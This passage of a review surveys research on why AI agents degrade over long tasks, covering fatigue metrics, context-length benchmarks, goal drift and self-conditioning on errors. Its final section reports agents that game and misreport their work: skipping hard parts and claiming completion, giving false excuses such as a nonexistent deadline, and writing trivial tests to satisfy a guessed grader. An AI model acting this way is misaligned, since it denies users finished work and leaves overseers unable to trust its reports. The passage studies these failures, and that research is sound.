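These tests compare finished answers. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, instead try to detect decline while a model is writing. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals at every new token:

- **Attention to the prompt:** how much of the attention in the model's last layer goes to the opening part of the prompt.
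- **Embedding drift:** how far the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, has moved from its state at the end of the prompt.
- **Entropy:** how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Very low entropy means that the model is almost certain what comes next, as it is when repeating itself.

A formula turns each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. The attention penalty rises as attention to the prompt falls, and the drift penalty rises with distance up to a cap. The entropy penalty applies only when entropy leaves a range that the researchers considered healthy. The index is then:

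Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

For example, if a fifth of the attention goes to the prompt, the attention penalty is 0.8. If the entropy and drift penalties are both 0.5, the index is 0.62.

Marwah and colleagues tested the index mainly on OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, by comparing it with how much the model repeated itself in 27,405 answers. The index ranked a highly repetitive answer above a less repetitive one about 98 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for entropy alone. These figures are less impressive than they sound because repetitive text usually has low entropy anyway, as the paper acknowledges.

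Attention alone did so only 31 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Answers generated with less attention to the prompt were therefore usually less repetitive, the opposite of the assumption behind the index. Yet attention has the largest weight in the formula. Marwah and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that attention reflects whether a model is following instructions, but their experiment measured repetition, not instruction following.

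The nine models studied had at most 13 billion parameters, and no answer was longer than 120 tokens. The index rose most sharply in the first five tokens. It therefore describes only a few sentences of a small model's writing, and can't show what happens to a large model after hours of work. Calculating it also requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies often don't provide.

The paper describes "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy meant to make the index easy to interpret. The term adds little to the measurements and could mislead readers by suggesting that a pause would help. "Repetition detector" would be a more accurate name for what the researchers have validated.

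### Lengthening an agent's context in LOCA-bench

Finding a sentence is much simpler than completing a job with tools. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents 15 kinds of task and varied how much information they had to handle. In one, the agent finds a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The experimenter can add courses, announcements and irrelevant messages without changing the instructions.

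The researchers made five versions of every task at each of seven lengths, giving 75 runs per model at each length. They measured length as the number of tokens it would take to print everything the agent needed to read, from 8,000 to 256,000. A program checked the final spreadsheet or database and marked the run right or wrong. The table shows success rates at five of the seven lengths and includes an imaginary agent discussed below.

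| Agent | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Imaginary agent with a constant error rate | 93.5% | 76% | 58% | 34% | 12% |

The falling scores don't show that a longer context made any of these agents more error-prone, although Zeng and colleagues present them as the effect of a growing context. A student with more courses has more exams, and each exam is another chance to make a mistake. The imaginary agent has a 6.5 percent chance of a fatal error for every 8,000 tokens of material, however much it has already read, and its scores resemble those of Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 failed only three of its 75 shortest runs, too few to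 distinguish a 4 percent failure rate from a 6.5 percent one. The other models' scores fall more slowly than they would if each model kept the error rate it had at 8,000 tokens.

At 256,000 tokens, the material also exceeded the context windows of Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. If a run outgrew the window, the harness dropped the oldest text, so some failures at that length may come from missing information.

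The trajectories give better evidence of a change in behaviour. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. One agent looked at the first 100 of more than 200 products in a shop's catalogue, found none that met the criteria and concluded that the catalogue had none. Another correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. The researchers say such failures were rare in short contexts but don't report how often each kind occurred.

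They also tried several ways of managing the context at 128,000 tokens. Clearing old tool results or old reasoning, or compacting the conversation, changed scores by less than 7 percentage points. Programmatic tool calling did better. The agent writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, so the intermediate output never enters the context. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7 to 49.3 percent and DeepSeek's from 10.7 to 24 percent. Opus 4.5 rose from 34 to 40 percent with the researchers' version and to 49.3 percent with Anthropic's. With only 75 runs per setting, any one of these gains could be partly due to chance, but all four models improved.

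Programmatic tool calling may improve performance for reasons other than the shorter context. It also removes opportunities for error, since a program that goes through every page of a catalogue won't stop after the first. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could let the agent use the same program but put all the intermediate output into its context.

A study of web agents, summarised by Albayaydh and colleagues, kept the task more nearly constant. Agents completed 40 to 50 percent of tasks with a short history, but fewer than 10 percent when the same tasks were part of a longer history, even though the necessary information was still in the context. In the trajectories, agents mostly appeared to lose track of the goal and repeat unproductive actions, rather than fail to find a fact.

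### Repeated work in long coding sessions

Programming agents show some of the same repetition. In *LoCoBench-Agent*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models programming tasks in projects of 10,000 to 1 million tokens. After about 12 turns, the agents increasingly reread files, repeated tool calls that had failed, and wrote long summaries that added no information.

In the original results, the efficiency score fell in longer conversations, but the comprehension score stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 out of 1 at every project size, and some models did slightly better on the largest projects. These results are more mixed than Albayaydh and colleagues suggest when they cite them as evidence that performance deteriorates at an accelerating rate as a conversation grows.

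Neither score shows whether the finished program worked. The comprehension score combines measures such as the variety of tools the agent used and the consistency of its naming. A large project also doesn't necessarily mean a large context, because agents usually began with an overview and a list of files, then opened what they needed, and the harness started compressing material once the context was 40 percent full.

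Compression may explain some of the rereading. If the agent had not used a file for five turns, the harness could reduce it to an outline, and the agent then had to reopen it to see the full text. Repeating a failed call without a meaningful change is harder to excuse. Qiu and colleagues don't say how often either happened, so it's unclear how much of the lost efficiency came from poor choices by the agent.

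### Goal drift

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the main experiment, the agent's overall goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. It first had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, then return to cutting emissions. In the harder version, after the switch, it also received emails and news articles that favoured profit.

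The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no competing goal. If an agent put 80 percent of its available money into low-emission companies in the baseline but only 60 percent after the switch, its score for drift through action was 0.2. A separate score for inaction measured the agent's failure to sell the high-emission shares it had bought earlier.

All four agents drifted in at least some conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never drifted through action in 240 runs, and the paper describes its adherence as nearly perfect for more than 100,000 tokens. But after 64 quarters in the harder version, Sonnet's inaction score was 0.72 out of a maximum of 1, as it bought the right shares but kept many of the wrong ones.

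Sonnet's good record also depended on an emphatic prompt that told it to pursue only the assigned goal. In another experiment, where the goal was profit and the messages argued for lower emissions, its drift score rose above 0.9 when the prompt simply stated the goal. All four models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the researchers also tested what caused the drift.

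In one test, a single repeated token replaced the profit-seeking phase, filling the same amount of space. The original goal was just as far back in the context, but most drift scores were much lower, so distance alone explained little of the drift. However, a repeated token may be easier to ignore than ordinary text, so the test doesn't show that 100,000 tokens of real documents would be harmless.

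In another experiment, they cleared the context after the profit-seeking phase but kept the fund's shares and the standing instructions. This is close to giving the same late work to a fresh agent. Drift no longer rose with the length of the earlier phase, so the original trend came from what had accumulated in the context, not from a more complicated portfolio.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they kept the users' messages but replaced the agents' earlier responses and tool calls with meaningless sentences. Agents did worse as the number of these altered exchanges grew, and those that had drifted most in the main experiment tended to be affected most. Many of these relationships were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

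They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Sonnet, which had not drifted through action in its own runs, did so when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the differences were again too small to rule out chance, but they suggest that an agent's later work depends partly on the quality of the earlier work in its context.

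## How an agent's own mistakes lead to more mistakes

Suppose an agent checking 100 invoices makes a mistake on invoice 40. It may carry a wrong state forward, so that later results that depend on the mistake, such as a running total, are also wrong. It may also fail to recover, meaning that it sees a sign of the mistake, such as a bank statement that disagrees with its total, but continues without fixing it. Self-conditioning refers only to a third effect, in which having the mistake in its context may make the agent more likely to misjudge an unrelated invoice, such as invoice 41.

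### Wrong states carried forward

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated the first of these problems. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received 400 ledger records, one per message, and had to process and number each one. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's answers, at about the hundredth record, so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Measured by step accuracy, the model made no new errors in the runs without reminders, because it still added one each time.

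Programming agents also keep working from earlier mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to switch to a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project. Across 1,184 failed runs, the error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, and its first visible sign came at about step 16. The typical failed run lasted 27 steps. A user who first saw trouble in the second half of such a run could easily conclude that the agent had become careless at that point.

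### The running-sum experiment

To study later errors without these complications, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user gives one word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right answer is −7.

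All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn would produce that result. Models could separately look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns, so the difficulty was doing both while keeping track of the total.

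Self-conditioning cannot explain this early fall, because a run stops counting as flawless at its first mistake, and until then the context contains no mistakes for the model to imitate. The evidence for self-conditioning is that step accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Step accuracy counts a correct addition as correct even when the total it adds to is wrong.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the whole history is correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the longer context. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors must be causing the extra drop, because the context is equally long in every version.

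Longer context and self-conditioning both reduced accuracy. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a clean history, and less accurate still when the history contained errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Greater size therefore largely removed the effect of context length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of self-conditioning.

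Step accuracy counts a correction to an earlier wrong total as an error, because the corrected total doesn't equal the previous total plus the new number. Such corrections were probably rare. Without writing out their reasoning, even the large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once, so they were unlikely to recalculate a sum of 100 numbers correctly.

### What self-conditioning would do to 100 invoices

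A hypothetical agent misjudges 1 percent of invoices until its first mistake and 3 percent after that. The chance that it has made no mistake before invoice t is 0.99^(t−1), so its average error rate at that invoice is 3% − 2% × 0.99^(t−1). The table compares this agent with one whose error rate stays at 1 percent.

| | Constant 1% | 1%, then 3% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate at invoice 1 | 1% | 1% |
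| Average error rate at invoice 50 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Average error rate at invoice 100 | 1% | 2.3% |
| Average number of errors in 100 invoices | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 37% |
| Chance of at most two errors | 92% | 69% |

The two agents are equally likely to get every invoice right, so a benchmark that fails a run at its first error can't detect self-conditioning, however strong it is. The difference between the agents matters to a user who can tolerate or repair a couple of mistakes, because the second agent exceeds that limit in almost a third of jobs, compared with about one in twelve for the first.

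It would also be easy to miss in a comparison of early and late work. The second agent's error rate averages 1.2 percent over the first 20 invoices and 2.2 percent over the last 20. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,500 verdicts for each group of 20 invoices, or nearly 130 runs.

### Reasoning before answering

Sinha and colleagues repeated the rewritten-history test on versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before they answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations of the text. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked on each turn more independently. The models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

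Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still made more errors when their history contained errors, even when the researchers supplied worked reasoning for each earlier answer. But that reasoning stayed in the context, while Qwen3's was removed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Qwen3's training from the effect of removing its earlier reasoning.

Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up in one reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. In these 2025 results, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all four. Because the test used a single reply with no earlier answers in the context, it doesn't show whether these models resist self-conditioning over a long run.

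Results from two other reasoning models suggest that reasoning may not remove the problem completely. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had o4-mini and GPT-5.2 predict eight moves at a time in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. When the first move was right, GPT-5.2 was much more likely to get the later ones right, and the effect was weaker in o4-mini. Pushkin and Abbé call this self-conditioning, but it could also have arisen because a correct first move may indicate an easier position, and a wrong one leaves the puzzle in a state from which the standard solution no longer works. They did not rewrite the earlier moves while keeping the next one equally hard, so their result is weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment.

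### Why a model might continue its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues propose that mistakes lead to more mistakes because of how language models learn. Much of their training is predicting what comes next in a text, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of errors is another error. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which could explain why their size did not prevent the problem.

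*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) supports this account with experiments on small models that had just seen one of their tool calls fail. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls, or shortening the error message, had almost no effect on the probability that they would repeat the call. But replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the failure stopped the repetition entirely. After a call had failed twice, the models were about 28 times as likely to repeat it as after one failure. They seem to have been copying the text of the call regardless of the message that it had failed. Similarly, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small programming models often wrote nearly the same program again after seeing their own failed attempt.

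A rival explanation is that models may not have learned how to recover from their own mistakes because their training data rarely included long histories of such mistakes followed by a recovery. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as heating an egg. In 59 percent of failed runs by three Qwen3 models, the agent took an action that moved it further from the goal or made the goal impossible. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30.

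The researchers replayed 72 of these failures by the smallest model, Qwen3-8B:

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| Replaced the first harmful action with the best one | 59% |
| Left the harmful action in place but chose the next two actions | 58% |

The model could therefore still have recovered from most of these mistakes, but it rarely did so by itself. A standard training method reduced its overall failure rate from 79 to 56 percent, but the share of tasks that it failed after a harmful action fell only from 51 to 49 percent. When He and colleagues added examples of recovery from the model's own mistakes, the model recovered more than three times as often as with the standard method.

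Training examples for self-correction may need to contain mistakes the model really makes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificially inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the inserted errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

Lack of practice explains poor recovery well, but it explains less clearly why a model would fail at an unrelated addition. The tendency to continue a pattern explains that failure more directly. Both explanations could be true, and training that rewards finished tasks could reduce both problems, so the success of reasoning models doesn't show which matters more.

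### Failing to notice and repair errors

Zhao and colleagues found that 71 percent of successful programming runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. Successful and failed runs produced visible signs of error about equally often (74 and 72 percent), but the agent acted on at least one of those signs in 92 percent of successful runs, compared with 37 percent of failed ones. Paying more attention to the signs might not have saved the failed runs, since some of their errors may have been harder to fix. The study also used models from 2025.

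Agents often have the information they need to correct a mistake but don't act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief that had led to the problem. A language model labelled the runs and no human checked its labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *ASIWorld* (2026) found that, in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but overlooked details when no error message prompted them.

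Telling an agent to check its work doesn't always help. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Reasoning seems to help models recover from errors on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as other models on problems where working step by step helps. On a test of logical pattern-matching, they recovered less often than the other models.

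Outside the laboratory task, it is hard to tell poor recovery from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled 48 percent of failures in ALFWorld, 33 percent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20 percent in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It might have been copying its earlier behaviour, but it might also have had a false belief about the shop or no better idea of what to try. The percentages therefore measure how often agents got stuck in these failed runs, whether or not self-conditioning was the reason.

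The same ambiguity affects a larger study, *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026). It compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, using 22 models and a benchmark of office and technical work. A tool call counted as off-path if most successful runs on that task did not use the tool. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path. But an unusual tool often takes several calls to use, and a wrong turn may take more unusual calls to undo, so the pattern could appear without self-conditioning.

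Lee also found that failed runs did not differ clearly from successful ones in their choice of tools until about three quarters of the way through, and concluded that agents drift gradually instead of failing through one early mistake. This result may still be consistent with the finding that decisive errors come early, because Lee's measure records only tool names. An agent that builds a website in the wrong folder uses the right tools almost to the end, so the measure would miss its early mistake.

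### The "no-recovery bottleneck"

If past errors cause new ones, one option is to hide earlier steps from the model. Pushkin and Abbé tested an extreme version, in which a separate model call made each move of a puzzle and received only the rules, the solution strategy and the current position. This generally worked better than having the model produce the whole solution at once. But because no call received the earlier moves, the model could not detect and undo a wrong one, a problem Pushkin and Abbé call the "no-recovery bottleneck".

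The bottleneck was severe in Checkers Jumping because errors were concentrated on a few hard moves. With 12 or more pieces on each side, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time but was almost perfect on most others. One move with that error rate is enough to bring the success rate for the whole puzzle below 50 percent. Majority voting across several attempts doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake. The hard moves differed between models, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

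Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its attempts disagreed, and by combining plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76 percent of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, whereas it could not get beyond 11 when it chose each move in isolation. Looking ahead slightly reduced its accuracy on easy moves but improved it on the hardest ones, perhaps because a wrong move leads to contradictions a few moves later. A short stretch of context can therefore help a model catch its errors, although it can also encourage the model to repeat them.

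### When the error is also in the files

In the running-sum task, the chat history contains the only copy of the total, so correcting the history also corrects the total. But an agent's mistakes usually persist in a file or database as well. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 perform when the history and the stored data don't match.

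The task was to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers took 319 half-finished runs in which an agent had saved a wrong entry. They left the grid as it was, changed only the history, and had a new agent continue each run. They counted how many of the next two or three squares that needed work ended up correct.

| Change to the history | Squares right |
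|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| Added a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Added a note giving the error and the correct entry | 66% |
| Rewrote the error as if the agent had saved the correct entry | 44% |

The agents did worse when the error was rewritten, and about two thirds of the loss came from squares that the rewritten step did not mention. The researchers don't know why, but if seeing the error were the main problem, rewriting it should have helped, at least with the other squares.

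This is evidence against a large self-conditioning effect from one visible mistake in these models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The rewritten history falsely implied that the square was finished, which could have hidden any benefit from removing the mistake. A single error is also much weaker exposure than the running-sum histories, some of which had only wrong answers. Most of the new agents used all 24 steps they were allowed, so some may have run out of steps before they could make repairs.

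In a second experiment with everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether an agent's change to a database had taken effect and whether the history showed it as successful. When the change had not taken effect, a false report of success cut the share of completed tasks from 45 to 28 percent. When the change had taken effect, a false report of failure cut the share from 49 to 38 percent. The false failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may account for some of its effect. In tasks where the original step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 percent of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4 percent after a true report of success.

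## Stopping early and cutting corners

Agents sometimes leave out most of the work and report it as done, as in the case of the 80 files. One possible reason is that the scoring procedure used in training rewarded runs that ended early or merely looked complete. This is a simpler explanation than a wish to avoid effort, which people suggest when they call the behavior laziness. A long context or a record of past mistakes can make an agent do a step badly, but neither readily explains why it would skip most of the steps and claim to have finished.

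### Greenblatt's observations

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 large tasks to do on their own. When the instructions were loose, Opus 4.5 regularly failed to do everything they asked for and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when it was difficult to tell at a glance whether they were complete. Its final reports often described at length what it had done and played down or left out what it hadn't.

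Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other things while it waits for a result, and to make it interruptible at several points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add any of the interruption points, and it tested nothing. The existing tests passed only because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt told it to remove the old versions, it did part of the job and again didn't mention the rest.

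The agents also gave excuses for stopping. If an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent might reply that it was leaving the work for the future, or that it had run out of time, even though there was no deadline. Greenblatt's harness let the agent exit only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task, and the agent sometimes stated this falsely. When he asked directly whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it had not, so the evidence of unfinished work was still in its context. But the model may not have taken that evidence into account when it claimed to be finished, since a direct question may prompt a fresh check.

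Opus 4.5 usually stopped early near the end of its 200,000-token window, often just before it would have run out of room. Opus 4.6 has a 1-million-token window, and Greenblatt estimates that its problems were milder and tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. No single rule fits both models, because Opus 4.6's problems usually began well after 200,000 tokens but well before its window was nearly full.

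The agents also chose the order of their work and may have left the hard parts until last, so the timing doesn't show that they became less likely to do the same work as the task went on.

This account is one expert's experience and doesn't include a count of failures. Greenblatt says that his tasks are unusually difficult and hard to check, and he expects fewer problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. His work also changed around when Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the two models hard to compare. He estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and he was more confident of progress on early stopping than on overselling.

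An AI company employee who replied to the essay didn't dispute its specific observations but thought it left out some good news. The employee argued that current models don't scheme against their developers or plan ways to cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes but was less sure that they don't plan to cover them up. Another reader reported that Opus 4.6, even with the larger window, had never finished reorganising code when the changes affected more than about 100 places in a program, and had never acknowledged that the work was unfinished.

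### How often agents finish too soon

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. In one case, the agent has to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. A program checks the results, so an agent can't pass just by writing a persuasive final report.

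In 1,053 of the 1,974 runs, the agent missed at least one required outcome. In 71 percent of those runs, the agent ended the case itself by calling a tool named "finish". When an agent clearly claimed that a case was complete, the claim was false about 32 percent of the time.

Few models averaged close to the limit of 150 actions per run. Averages ranged from 46 to 127 across models, with Claude Opus 5 at 71. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because after every action the harness gave the agent an updated file of the facts it had found.

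However, many of these agents may have stopped because they hadn't found out what else the case required. The harness didn't show them the list of required outcomes, and they had to discover much of the work by asking insurers, clinics and suppliers. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30 to 92 percent for one model and from 44 to 97 percent for the other. So these two models usually did all the work when told what it was. Some of the other early finishes may have been honest handoffs by agents that were stuck.

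Rates of false success also vary widely between settings, so a rate from one kind of task is a poor guide to how often an agent will overclaim in another. An earlier study cited in the paper found that false success accounted for 45 to 48 percent of failures in some simulated customer-service tasks, but only 3 percent in another set where the user could also change things. In a third environment, the figure was 76 percent among runs in which agents assessed their own work.

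### How rewards can make stopping pay

Suppose an agent in training has done most of a task and would get an expected reward of 0.80 out of 1 if it stopped now. The next part of the work would take five steps and 20,000 tokens, and would raise the expected reward to 0.82. If the score depends only on the quality of the result, the agent does better by continuing. Any one of the three training rules in the table would make stopping the better choice.

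| Training rule | Expected reward for continuing | Stopping pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty of 0.0015 per thousand tokens | 0.82 − 0.03 = 0.79 | The penalty is above 0.001 per thousand tokens |
| 5% risk that the harness cuts the run off and it earns nothing | 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78 | The risk is above 2.4% |
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 0.99^5 × 0.82 = 0.78 | The discount factor is below 0.995 |

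A length penalty deducts reward for each extra token or step. Here it deducts 0.03, more than the 0.02 that the extra work adds. The risk of a cutoff lowers the expected reward by about 0.04, because the agent could lose the reward for everything it has already done. A discount makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, so 0.82 five steps from now is worth less than 0.80 now.

The model doesn't have to do these sums. If runs that stop early score slightly better, training can turn stopping early into a habit.

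All three rules would still favour continuing if the next part added 0.10 instead of 0.02. They discourage work that adds little to the grader's score. For example, the agent that marks the last 20 of 100 invoices as matching without opening them gets six of them wrong. A grader that checks ten of the 100 verdicts at random would miss all six errors in 52 percent of runs. A grader that reads only the final report would never find them, so opening those invoices would earn no extra reward, and even a tiny penalty for the added work would reduce the total.

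The rules differ in when they encourage stopping. A length penalty of this kind is the same 0.03 for 20,000 tokens at any point in a run, but the risk of a cutoff rises as the window fills. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the remaining work is equally likely to take any amount up to 20,000. After using 100,000 tokens, the agent has no risk of exceeding the limit. At 181,000 the risk is 5 percent, and at 190,000 it is 50 percent.

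Cutoffs in training would therefore explain why Opus 4.5 tended to stop just before its window filled. Greenblatt suggests this explanation, along with length penalties. If the training harness handled compaction badly or not at all, the model could have lost its whole reward by running past the limit. This is a guess about how Anthropic trained the model.

### Changing the incentives in training

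Developers use rules like these. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that penalises answers in proportion to their length beyond a threshold. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a score of −1 to any answer that exceeds the maximum length, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer scores 0, a 5 percent risk of exceeding the limit would lower the expected score in the example above by about 0.09, more than four times what the extra work adds.

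Agents often have fewer turns and less context in training than they will have later. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained programming agents with at most 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens of context, mainly to save money, then tested them with 150 turns and 131,000 tokens. The agent had to submit its finished repair in a separate action, so a run that hit a limit before submitting left nothing to test. This setup never rewards an agent for anything it does after the sixtieth turn, but that doesn't establish whether agents stop too early when they have higher limits.

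*DLER* (2025) offers evidence that a model can learn to stop well short of a length limit. When training cut off answers at 4,000 tokens, they settled at about 2,000. The model earned no reward on many hard questions within the limit, so it learned mainly from easy questions that needed only short answers. After the researchers rebalanced the training questions, answers shortened at first but then grew to use the full allowance. *DLER* studied single answers rather than agent runs, where stopping too soon can leave whole parts of a job undone.

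*Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a length penalty on agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that agents answer by searching through documents, the penalty reduced the average number of turns by 14 percent (from 5.41 to 4.66) and the number of correct answers by 23 percent (from 29.5 to 22.6 percent of questions).

Without a length penalty, reinforcement learning made answers longer, even for questions the model already got right. In the agent tasks, the excess on such questions reached 31 percent. Wan and colleagues explain that once every attempt at an easy question is correct, the reward no longer favours the shorter ones, while training on hard questions continues to encourage longer answers. So the preference for short runs comes from developers, who add it partly because long runs cost more, and isn't inherent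 to reinforcement learning.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest results on discounting. It trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 to do jobs across simulated everyday apps, with and without a discount of 0.95 per turn. With the discount, the first turn of a successful 10-turn run is credited with 63 percent of the final reward, compared with 38 percent for a successful 20-turn run, so training favours the shorter of two successful runs.

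| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed with the discount | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The gap for the smallest model is within the usual variation between training runs, but the gaps for the other two are harder to explain that way. Compared with a standard training method, discounting shortened the agent's runs by 9 percent with the smallest model and 20 percent with the middle one. The losses were concentrated in medium and hard tasks, where the agent needed the steps that discounting had discouraged.

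An all-or-nothing reward also fails to distinguish partial progress from none. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others. An agent that moves the alarm but turns off only one of the others gets zero, the same as an agent that reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. Ma and colleagues instead rewarded each part at the turn where the agent completed it, which raised the success rate by about 4 to 5 percentage points over the standard method. Adding the same partial credit only to the final score brought no consistent benefit.

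These experiments show that the reward can produce shorter and less successful runs. They don't show how many of the extra failures came from the agent declaring the job finished with work remaining, since a shorter run can also fail because the agent chose a hasty approach or skipped a check. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model with different penalties, give each copy the same 80 files, and count how many it opened.

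### Guessing what the grader checks

Another explanation concerns what the grader checks rather than how long the run takes. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that reasoned in writing about which tests an evaluation would probably run. They then wrote a couple of easy tests of their own and declared the task done once those passed, without meeting the real requirement.

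Fu borrows an example from Google DeepMind in which an agent has to write a function that processes a list. The agent writes one test, which checks that an empty list produces an empty list, and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The test passes, but the function is useless for every other input.

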